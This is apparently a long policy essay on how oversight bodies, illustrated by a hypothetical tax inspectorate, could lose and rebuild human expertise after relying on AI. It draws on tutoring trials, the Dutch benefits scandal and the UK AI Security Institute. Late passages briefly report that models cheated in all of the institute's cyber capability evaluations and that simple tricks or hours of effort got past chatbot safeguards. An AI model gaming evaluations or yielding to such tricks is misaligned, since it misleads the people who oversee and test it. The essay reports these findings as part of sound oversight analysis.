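Doing 10% of cases by hand raises the number of auditors the inspectorate needs from 27 to about 38, assuming each works 220 days a year. That is 40% more labour, but still far less than the 30,000 days it would need without AI. Each auditor would do about eight unaided cases a year, or one every six or seven weeks.

The inspectorate should choose the unaided cases at random, so that auditors don't pick the easy ones. Auditors should also decide these cases before they see the AI's answer. Even then, the practice might not fully protect their skills. The Polish doctors kept working without AI on some days, but on those days they found fewer adenomas than they had before they started using AI (the reason is unclear). The inspectorate would also need to test its auditors.

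Those eleven extra posts would be an obvious target for cuts when money was short. A finance director could remove them without reducing the number of cases completed, and nothing would visibly go wrong until the AI failed. The history of test readiness suggests she probably would cut them, even if the law required the inspectorate to report on its unaided skills every two years.

The unaided cases are easier to justify if they are also useful every year. Subcritical experiments continued after the readiness budget disappeared because the laboratories needed the data anyway. The inspectorate could compare its 300 unaided decisions with what the AI would have decided, and use the differences to estimate how often the AI is wrong. If the AI misses a serious problem in 5% of cases, the comparison should reveal about 15 misses if the auditors catch them all. The margin of error would be about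 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a 5% error rate from 1%, but not from 6%.

The inspectorate could further protect funding for the unaided cases by making them a condition of using AI. Their cost would then come out of the savings from AI, and a manager who wanted to end the cases would have to give up those savings too.

Periodic exercises with the tools switched off would reduce output less, and would test things that scattered unaided cases cannot. If everyone stops using AI for the same week, the staff find out whether they can still open the old files, who decides when two auditors disagree, and how quickly a backlog builds up. One week every quarter would reduce the year's completed cases by about 6%. The exercise should use real cases and follow some of them through to a decision, since Unicorn revealed problems that a seminar would probably have missed.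 It would also be better not to announce the date far in advance.

Case files should include the reasons for a decision as well as the result. AI may make the files easier to search, but it can't find reasons that nobody wrote down. The most useful notes would explain what made the auditor suspicious, which explanations she rejected, and what would have changed her mind. She should write them herself, because if an AI system drafts them and she only approves them, the file may look complete even though nobody at the inspectorate has followed the argument.

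Each year the inspectorate could hide the results of some old cases and ask recent recruits to decide them from the evidence alone. If a recruit disagreed with the original decision, a senior auditor would check whether the recruit made a mistake, the file was unclear, or the first auditor was wrong. This would take a few days per recruit.

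## Can AI tutors and written records shorten relearning?

Auditors who relearn their trade on live cases have to wait for the difficult ones, and some kinds come up only once a year. A tutoring program could give them thirty such cases in a month and correct their mistakes as they go. The best evidence that this can work comes from two programs the American armed forces funded before language models existed.

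### SHERLOCK and the Digital Tutor

In the 1980s the US Air Force had trouble training the technicians who repaired electronics from its F-15 fighters. Parker explains in *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* that the repair shops' first priority was to keep aircraft flying, so they gave the hardest faults to their most experienced people, and trainees seldom practised on those faults. The technicians also had step-by-step guides and machines that diagnosed their own faults. Parker thought that relying on these aids gave technicians a false sense of security and made it harder for them to develop the expertise they would need when no guide covered a fault.

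SHERLOCK was a computer tutor that simulated the shop's test equipment and gave trainees 34 faults to trace. A trainee who got stuck could ask for hints at five levels, from a summary of what she had done so far to detailed instructions for the next step.

Researchers tested SHERLOCK at two F-15 bases with 32 technicians. They matched the technicians in pairs by skill and randomly chose one of each pair to use SHERLOCK, for an average of 20 hours over about three weeks. The others continued their ordinary on-the-job training. The two groups started roughly level on a test where technicians talked through how they would find a fault. Afterwards, the SHERLOCK group was about 20 points ahead. Its members averaged 28 months of experience but scored about as well as technicians with nine and a half years. Five to six months later, they were still about 15 points ahead of the other group.

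*Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs* (Gott, 1995) reports a similar experiment on a second version, with 54 technicians at three bases. This time the researchers also tested the technicians on equipment they had never seen.

| Average score | Ordinary training | SHERLOCK 2 | Experienced technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken test, familiar equipment | 59 | 95 | 85 |
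| Written test, familiar equipment | 75 | 87 | 86 |
| Spoken test, new equipment | 55 | 82 | 91 |
| Written test, new equipment | 72 | 80 | 88 |

(The first row gives one of two spoken tests, which had similar results.)

On the new equipment, the SHERLOCK 2 group closed between half and three quarters of the gap with the experienced technicians, so its members had learned more than the answers to a fixed set of problems. They also replaced far fewer parts by guesswork, which technicians tend to resort to when they run out of ideas.

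DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later tried to use its Digital Tutor to turn Navy recruits with no background in computer systems into experts within 16 weeks. Fletcher and Morrison (2014), in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, compared 12 of the tutor's graduates with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course. They also tested 12 technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience, whom supervisors and colleagues had picked as the best available.

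Teams of three spent two and a half days fixing faults. The Digital Tutor's graduates solved about twice as many problems as the experienced technicians and took fewer harmful or unnecessary steps. They also did much better on a knowledge test. The experienced technicians did better only in a security exercise, and the groups were so small that even this difference could have been chance. The developers had found no security expert who was also good at one-on-one teaching, so they had taught much of that subject through lectures.

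The developers may have taught to the test, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *DARPA Digital Tutor Four Months to Total Technical Expertise* worried. But Fletcher and Morrison worked for an outside institute, and the exercises used the kinds of servers and software found on Navy ships. Ninety-seven veterans, most of them unemployed, took a civilian version of the course. All but one of those who looked for a computing job found one within six months, though some would presumably have found jobs anyway.

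Both programs took a great deal of work to build. SHERLOCK 2 came out of more than ten years of research, including studies of how hundreds of technicians solved problems. For the Digital Tutor, the developers auditioned experts in half-hour lessons and chose 24 to teach a complete 16-week course one to one. They recorded every lesson of the course and modelled the program on those lessons. About half the money went on finding these experts and running their course.

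Neither program became a common way to train technicians, and the reasons are partly guesswork. SHERLOCK covered only one kind of work, and it first ran on specialised Xerox computers, so its developers had to rewrite it for the ordinary PCs in the repair shops. Fletcher and Morrison describe the Digital Tutor as expensive to develop and use, but they expected it to save money because classroom training plus seven years of learning on the job would cost about 62% more per person. However, whoever funds a tutor pays at the start, while the savings come later and often go to a different organisation.

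Other developers would also have found the Digital Tutor hard to copy. Matuschak complains in *DARPA Digital Tutor* that the published descriptions are too thin to build on. Fletcher (2017) reports in *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise* that a 2017 workshop on digital tutors agreed they were ready for wider use. Ramachandran (2018) describes a cheaper tutor for the same kind of Navy recruit, which its developers built on an ordinary budget and schedule.

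Language models should make such tutors cheaper, because they can write practice cases and hints that programmers used to write by hand. But if expert teaching accounts for half the cost, making everything else free would only halve it. The best time for an agency to build a tutor is before it needs one, because once its experts are gone it would have nobody to record. A tutor built without them might resemble the Digital Tutor's security lessons, after which recruits did no better than those who took the classroom course.

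### With the tutor and without it

The technicians and sailors took their tests without a tutor's help. This matters because people can do very well with an AI system and learn little from it.

Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with Turkish high school students practising mathematics. Some students could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some had a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had no AI. Both AI groups did better than the others while practising. But on an exam without AI, after four 90-minute sessions, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, according to Park and colleagues. The students who got hints showed no such decline, but they apparently did no better on the exam than the students who had practised without AI.

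Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than in a class built around active learning.

These were students, and an auditor relearning something she once knew should progress faster. She may also be under more pressure to finish the work. If a tutor will give her the answer to a real case, she has good reason to take it and move on, as the Finnish accountants did with their program. An inspectorate could reduce the temptation by making auditors record their own view before the tutor offers a hint, and by judging the course only on cases they decide without the tutor.

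### Learning practical skills without a teacher

Solving a mathematics problem requires little tacit knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could help with laboratory work, which requires more. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and eight weeks to learn a series of biology techniques. Their only training was in safety and how to use language models. All of them could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025.

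The main measure was how many people completed three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did, compared with five of the 76 without them, which was not a significant difference.

This is weak evidence that the models were useless, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they did not finish.

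The models seem to have helped with some tasks more than others. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and uncontaminated through repeated transfers, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. The difference just missed statistical significance, but the people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. In molecular cloning, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials. People who used them made their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

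Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video can show how an experienced person holds a flask, much as Collins's physicists learned where to put the capacitor by visiting a working laser. The 55% is also surprising, because the researchers had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a mentor. Some of the tacit knowledge that people could get only by visiting a laboratory in 1971 may now be available to anyone who can find the right video, though few people have made videos about skills such as auditing a shipping company.

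The trial has several limits as a guide to relearning. Participants kept their models throughout, so it doesn't show how well they would have done without them afterwards. Newer models may make fewer mistakes about sequences and materials. The participants were also beginners, who Hong and colleagues suggest may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. An auditor who did the work herself six years ago is more able to do both, so she might get more out of a language model than a new recruit.

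### What the files leave out

An agency's own files are another source of teaching material. Suppose the tax inspectorate has 40,000 closed cases from before it began using AI. A language model could find the dozen most similar to an auditor's current case, explain how her predecessors argued each of them, and turn them into exercises. It might even identify habits that no manual mentions, such as nearly always asking for a second valuation when a case involved patents.

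But much of what the auditors did was never recorded. The file shows the price an auditor accepted, but seldom the two other methods she tried first and why she rejected them. It probably doesn't mention that she called a colleague who had dealt with the same company. Records of exceptions are particularly misleading. If the director agreed over lunch to waive a penalty because a flood had destroyed the company's books, the file may show only that there was no penalty. A model might then invent a plausible reason, or teach recruits that such companies don't pay penalties.

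Scientific papers have the same kinds of gaps, according to Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. Papers record conclusions but mostly omit failed attempts and practical knowledge, such as which published methods need undocumented adjustments. This missing material can be very valuable. Bisht and colleagues cite a study in which a model that had learned from unpublished failed experiments was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

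An inspectorate's files may be better than scientific papers in this respect. Companies can appeal, so auditors often have to give reasons that will stand up in court. Those reasons justify the final decision, though, and may not include whatever first made the auditor suspicious.

Files created after the AI system arrived are likely to be less useful for relearning, because they mostly show what the system decided. Gerlach and Lange (2026) argue in *Fading Memories* that machine learning can also make an organisation lose knowledge faster. A program that follows fixed rules is a fairly stable store of knowledge, which is why the Finnish accountants could learn from their old program's results. A machine learning system makes predictions from past data, so it becomes less accurate as the world changes, and people have to keep repairing it. In their model, repeated cycles of use and repair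 can speed up this loss of knowledge.

This is a theory, and they have not measured the size of the effect, but it could plausibly happen at the inspectorate. If staff retrain the system every two years on recent cases, and the system decided most of those cases, its mistakes enter the next version's training data. Each time, fewer auditors remain who could spot them.

### When AI teaches people to check AI

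Suppose the inspectorate stops using its AI system because the system has been missing profits that companies move abroad as royalty payments. The inspectorate then retrains its auditors with an AI tutor built on the same model. If the model doesn't recognise the royalty scheme, the tutor won't set exercises about it and might even mark an auditor wrong for raising it. The auditors could finish the course with good scores and still miss the scheme, as the AI system did.

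Much of the course would not have this problem. When the tutor explains how to depreciate a machine, an auditor can check the rule in the tax code. The danger is mainly in lessons on what should make auditors suspicious, because they can't look that up, and it is the skill they most need for checking an AI system.

The inspectorate could build the tutor on a rival company's model instead. If each model misses 10% of serious problems and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of them. If they make the same mistakes, both will still miss 10%. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models from four providers the same scientific tasks, such as proposing hypotheses, and found that their answers converged. Models with similar ideas about chemistry may not miss the same tax schemes, but the inspectorate shouldn't count on getting anywhere near 1%.

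An older model from the original company is a worse choice if the two models share training data or methods, because it may have the same fault. It might predate the fault, but the inspectorate would have to know when the fault began to be sure. Its training data would also include less of the recent law.

Another safeguard is to have people write the final exam, which can reveal what the tutor failed to teach. The examiners should know the work and be independent of whoever built the tutor, as Fletcher and Morrison were. Such examiners are hard to find for an agency that has lost its experts, but writing an exam takes much less expert time than teaching a course. Three retired auditors could test several hundred people. They might not know about schemes that companies have invented since they retired, so the inspectorate should also borrow an examiner from another country.

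Past cases with verified outcomes are probably the best safeguard, because the right answer comes from a court judgment or a confession rather than from a model. The inspectorate would need many of them to cover rare schemes. Suppose the tutor teaches auditors to overlook one kind of scheme. If that scheme appears in a tenth of the verified cases, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one example. If it appears in one case in a hundred, the chance falls to 18%, and the inspectorate would need about 300 cases to raise it to 95%.

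Verified cases cover only schemes that someone has already caught. The inspectorate could add cases by having an examiner plant errors in real accounts, although she can plant only the kinds she can think of. It should also withhold the test cases from the tutor and leave out famous ones. Those are probably in a language model's training data, so the tutor may teach auditors to recognise the company instead of the scheme.

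## Could an oversight body that depends on AI regain its own competence in time?

A tutor and a well-designed exam help only after an inspectorate has decided to retrain its auditors. Before that, someone has to notice that the AI system is making mistakes and convince the people in charge. Both steps could take longer under AI dependence, which means that an organisation can no longer do a task acceptably without an AI system. The work may also change while the auditors are relearning it.

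### Oversight bodies that already use AI

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to flag childcare benefit applications that might be fraudulent. The program treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) reports that a parliamentary inquiry concluded the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021.

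Engineers at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems for the government, reported in July 2026 that they had used leading models to look for security weaknesses in the institute's own research platform. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that people already use AI to draft contracts and analyse legal documents, but discusses AI making judicial decisions only as a possibility.

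Neither the Dutch authority nor the British institute is a known case of AI dependence. Frimpong uses the Dutch scandal to illustrate lasting harm to families and public trust, and does not claim that officials forgot how to assess an application. The British engineers were running an exercise on a platform they knew well.

A few examples can't show how common AI dependence is among regulators, auditors and courts. An inspectorate could also be dependent for years without knowing it, since the Finnish accounting firm discovered its own dependence only after it dropped its program.

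### From a hidden fault to a proven recovery

Suppose the tax inspectorate's AI system starts approving royalty payments that an experienced auditor would question. The inspectorate has to get through six stages before its own auditors can reliably catch them. The times below are invented, in months:

| Stage | Quick recovery | Slow recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | 3 | 36 |
| Agreeing that it matters | 1 | 12 |
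| Securing money and authority | 3 | 12 |
| Hiring | 4 | 16 |
| Training | 6 | 36 |
| Proving competence on real cases | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 23 | 124 |

The quick recovery assumes most of the old auditors are still there and only need practice. In the slow recovery, hiring takes as long as the FBI took to hire a linguist, and training takes about as long as it took to train an air traffic controller. Some stages could overlap, which would shorten both totals, but in the slow recovery four years pass before the inspectorate agrees that it has a problem.

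Dependence on AI makes faults harder to notice because the people best placed to spot them are those whose skills have faded. Complaints can partly make up for this if the system accuses innocent people. The Dutch families had every reason to complain, though the authority still used its program for about six years. But a company whose improper royalty payment gets through has no reason to tell anybody. An auditor has to notice something odd in the accounts, and the auditors have stopped reading them. If the system flags fewer companies than last year, the director may even conclude that companies have become more honest.

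Suppose one auditor does become suspicious. Her colleagues can't easily tell whether she is right, and she may not be sure herself, because she is out of practice and the system has usually been right before. The director has figures on how many cases the system completes, but not on what it misses. Agreeing with her would also mean reopening thousands of decisions and admitting that he approved a faulty system. Frimpong points out that organisations avoid assigning blame for failed AI systems, partly to limit their legal exposure.

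Leaders can be slow to act even when the experts are confident. The AI Security Institute reported in May 2024 that basic tricks could get past the safeguards of leading models. In November 2026 it told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that current safety techniques had significant limitations. One commentator, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026), thought it took that letter and a cyberattack on the benefits ministry to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

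### Why recovery could be quick

The later stages should be much easier for most oversight bodies than for a shipyard or a weapons laboratory, because an auditor needs little more than files, a computer and knowledge of the law. Accounting firms and foreign inspectorates may still employ people who can do the work, and recently retired auditors can come back. AI tutors may also shorten the training.

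However, even a fully competent staff may be too small to manage without AI. Working unaided, the 27 auditors in the earlier example could complete only 594 of their 3,000 cases a year, or about a fifth. The inspectorate would need 137 auditors to complete them all, 110 more than it has. It might therefore regain its judgement within two years but take far longer to restore its former output.

Another AI system could cover much of the difference while the auditors focus on the most important cases. The inspectorate might choose an open-weight model, which it can download and run itself, so no supplier can withdraw it. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap is similar for tax work, the inspectorate would lose little by switching. The replacement might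 still share the old system's fault, so auditors would have to check a random sample of its decisions.

### How fast Britain built its AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a useful test of how quickly a government can acquire scarce expertise. It began in June 2023 as a taskforce in the science department. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that the department, with roughly 1,500 civil servants, then employed one researcher working on the most advanced AI systems, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years' combined experience. By the end of October the total was 150 years, according to Hogarth (2023), the taskforce's chair.

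(Total years of experience is a crude measure, since two people with ten years each count the same as twenty beginners with one. It also doesn't show whether they can work as a team.)

Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported that after almost eight months the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before companies released them. The institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced its first published test results in May 2024, about eleven months after the institute started. By then it had more than 30 technical researchers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole staff at roughly 100 in May 2026, although the AI Security Institute itself counts more than 100 technical staff.

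The first output therefore took between eight and eleven months. The institute was clearly doing valuable work by April 2026, when it published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model. Security experts widely cited the findings.

The institute did this without matching private pay. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some described the job as a "tour of duty". People might feel less devoted to working for a tax inspectorate, but it wouldn't have to compete with salaries that high.

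Money and political support helped a lot. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the institute, and the taskforce got a director from his office. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece published in September 2026, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart. The British government promised another £120 million in October, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. An inspectorate that has just discovered an expensive mistake may not get the same funding or political support.

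The institute was also building a new kind of expertise, so its record doesn't show how fast people regain expertise they have lost. It succeeded largely because companies and universities had already trained the people it needed. Its first researchers included people from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and its chief technology officer came from OpenAI.

The institute still depends on AI companies for access to their models. It has no regulatory power, and The New York Times reports that companies do not tell the institute's researchers how they train their best systems. In March 2026 the minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, described the institute's work as a close collaboration that enables information-sharing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access to Mythos, so equally skilled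 government researchers elsewhere could not have run the same tests.

Other parts of the British state are becoming dependent in a similar way. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for the government's biosecurity work, including a new laboratory, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits save money now but could make the government reluctant to stop using those companies' models later.

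### What switching off the system leaves behind

Frimpong argues that an organisation doesn't return to its old condition when it withdraws an AI system. He uses "AI debris" for what remains and still affects its decisions. The staff may have lost the skill to do the work, which he calls capability debris. The system's classifications may stay in the files as though they were accurate. Old routines may survive too. For example, the inspectorate's case form might still require a risk score, so cases without one sit at the bottom of the pile.

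The argument is sensible, but Frimpong offers little new evidence that skill is lost. One of his two cases is a recruiting program that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and then dropped because it marked down applications from women. He admits that nobody has independently verified how the program affected Amazon's recruiters afterwards, so any claim about its lasting influence is an inference. In the other case, the Dutch inquiry documented injustice to families. For evidence of lost skill, he relies mainly on older research about automation, including the Finnish accounting study.

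Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing an AI system. Among other things, an organisation would assess whether its staff could still do the old task competently, look for the system's classifications in its current records, and name somebody responsible for the remaining problems. He concedes that few organisations would volunteer to document their own failures like this, and suggests that regulators or large customers should require it. When the organisation is a regulator, its legislature or the national audit office would have to require it.

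The last cases that auditors decided themselves may also be too old to help much. If the inspectorate has used the system for eight years, those cases may concern tax rules that no longer exist, and the retired auditors who could explain them have been away from the work just as long.

### Could the outside experts disappear too?

The case for quick recovery depends heavily on other people keeping the skill, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to invest less in human skills as soon as a task looks likely to be automated, even before AI can do it well. A student who expects AI to take over auditing will choose a different career, and an accounting firm that expects the same will train fewer juniors. If the inspectorate's system fails ten years later, there may be few experienced auditors anywhere to hire.

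They argue more broadly that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people's work. As AI takes over more of that work, people could lose influence even if no AI system tries to seize power. Oversight would also weaken, because AI systems would do too much, too quickly, for people to follow. People might then need more AI to review the first systems' work. For example, an auditor can relearn how to check a company's annual price list, but this will not help much if the company's software now sets a new price for every shipment.

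Kulveit and colleagues support these claims with reasoning and analogies, but don't measure what happened to skill in any profession. One analogy is with oil-rich states, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to respond to them. They also report that labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60% for more than a century, so earlier waves of automation did not have the effect they fear. They argue that AI is different because it may eventually do nearly all mental work better than people, while earlier machines took over particular tasks. Their argument depends mainly on this difference, and past figures can't settle whether they are right.

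*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A failure serious enough to make governments switch off their AI systems would interrupt that progress and would probably persuade some students that auditing was worth learning. But those students would need years to become experienced auditors, which would be too late to help the first inspectorate that needed them.

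The risk probably varies a lot between professions. Private companies need accountants for their own reasons, and may keep enough of them practicing. Aviation regulators can't rely on other employers in the same way for people who can approve an aircraft design.

### Years of relearning and months of AI progress

The AI Security Institute reports that leading models can complete increasingly long cyber tasks on their own, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has become faster. Models in 2026 can complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. If task length doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years, roughly the time the quick recovery takes. At that rate, models would be completing tasks that take a skilled person about eight months of full-time work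 by the time the auditors were ready.

The same calculation for the slow recovery gives 31 doublings, or a factor of about two billion. This is not a credible forecast, and it mostly shows why such trends should not be extended over ten years.

Even the two-year figure is uncertain. The institute measured a narrow set of cyber tasks, and progress elsewhere may be slower. It has also found that models do better when testers let them use more computing power, which changes how fast progress appears. In July 2026 it reported finding cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score doesn't necessarily show high capability.

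Progress in AI also matters much less to some inspectors than to others. A bridge inspector who needs five years to relearn her trade will return to much the same bridges. But someone who learned to test AI systems in 2024 and then stopped would have a lot to relearn. Basic tricks were enough to defeat the safeguards the institute tested that year, whereas in 2026 its specialists needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Tax auditors are probably somewhere in between, because the law changes slowly but companies can use AI to look for new ways around it.

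Reorganisation alone can take a long time. When Burnham's government broke up the institute's parent department in July 2026, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that a new organisation takes twelve months to get going, which he equated with three generations of leading AI models (reported in Computer Weekly).

In its letter to Burnham, the institute said it believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it comes from people who already do this work and have a large budget. An agency that first had to relearn the work would be in a worse position.

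### When a slow recovery is good enough

A slow recovery does little harm if the inspectorate can find and reverse the mistakes later. Suppose the law lets it reopen a company's accounts for six years. In the quick recovery, it stops using the faulty system after four months and its auditors are ready after 23 months, so they can still correct every case. In the slow recovery, the system makes mistakes for four years and the auditors are ready more than six years after the last mistake, when every case is too old to reopen.

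Some harm is permanent even when the law sets no time limit. Frimpong reports that youth-protection services removed children from their homes more than 1,600 times as an indirect result of the Dutch scandal. By 2021, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress payments. If the tax authority had regained its skill faster, it could have prevented some later harm, but it could not have undone what had already happened to these families.

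Speed matters most when a fault spreads. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. They had to decide within days which systems were at risk. A cybersecurity agency that needed even two years to regain its judgement would have had to rely on another country's experts or on an AI system it could not check. An inspectorate's own AI system can also spread a mistake if staff train the next version on past decisions.

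An oversight body can give itself time to rebuild its competence if it has the power to stop whatever it oversees. The FAA restricted flights at busy airports after it fired its striking controllers, and a medicines regulator could refuse to approve new drugs until its reviewers were competent again. Such a pause would be very costly, and companies would press the regulator to resume approvals before it was ready.

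For advanced AI, such pauses have so far depended largely on the companies. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Six weeks is much shorter than even the quick recovery, and the AI Security Institute had no power to order a longer delay.
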